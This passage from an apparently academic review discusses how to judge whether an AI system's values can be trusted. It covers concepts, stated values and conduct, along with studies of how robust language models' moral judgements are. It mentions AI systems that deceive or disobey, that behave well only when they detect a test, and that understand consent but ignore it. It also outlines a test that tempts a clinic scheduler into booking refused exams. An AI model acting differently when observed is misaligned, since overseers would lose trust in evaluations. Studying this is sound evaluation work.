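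They also ask whether people are a good model for safe AI, given that humans fight wars, favour their own group and fall for manipulation. They recommend copying only selected properties, such as robust perception, cooperation and the ability to understand other minds. This is sensible, but some useful properties are hard to separate from harmful ones. For example, understanding other minds helps both nurses and fraudsters notice when someone is frightened.

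Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, is more pessimistic about the aim itself. He argues that there is no single set of human values for a system to match, and that a system flexible enough to be useful will also be able to deceive and disobey. In his view, people should expect no more of advanced AI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals, whose conduct is acceptable to almost everyone almost all the time. He also expects such systems to differ too much from people in their bodies and abilities to share a framework of representations with them. The convergence hypotheses predict the opposite, and if they are right, this part of his case is weaker. His point about the variety of human values does not depend on whether they are right.

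### Concepts, statements and conduct

Trusting an AI system's values could mean believing that it understands the relevant concepts, that it gives an honest and stable account of what it values, or that it behaves well. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

| What someone trusts | Useful evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The system's concepts | Unusual cases; altering the system's representations | The system understands consent and ignores it |
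| Its statements about values | The same questions in many different forms | The answers are stable but don't guide its actions |
| Its conduct | Its choices when breaking a rule would pay | The system behaves well only when it detects a test |

A language model's statements about moral questions are easy to collect but less stable than they look. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers could change when they relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about the models' moral judgements don't hold up. An answer that depends on how the options are labelled is doubtful evidence of a value.

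*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Among models from the same company, the larger and more capable ones were further from the American average. They probably understood the scenarios at least as well as the smaller models did, but they seem to have weighed the moral considerations differently, as two people with the same concepts might. Being far from the American average is not necessarily bad, but the finding counts against the expectation that values converge as concepts do.

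Testing conduct means giving a system a reason to do the wrong thing. The clinic could give its scheduling system a target it can meet only by booking examinations that patients have refused, and make the test look like an ordinary working day. To find out whether brain similarity is related to the result, researchers would need to run such tests on models with high and low brain scores but similar ability and training. None of the brain studies described here did this.
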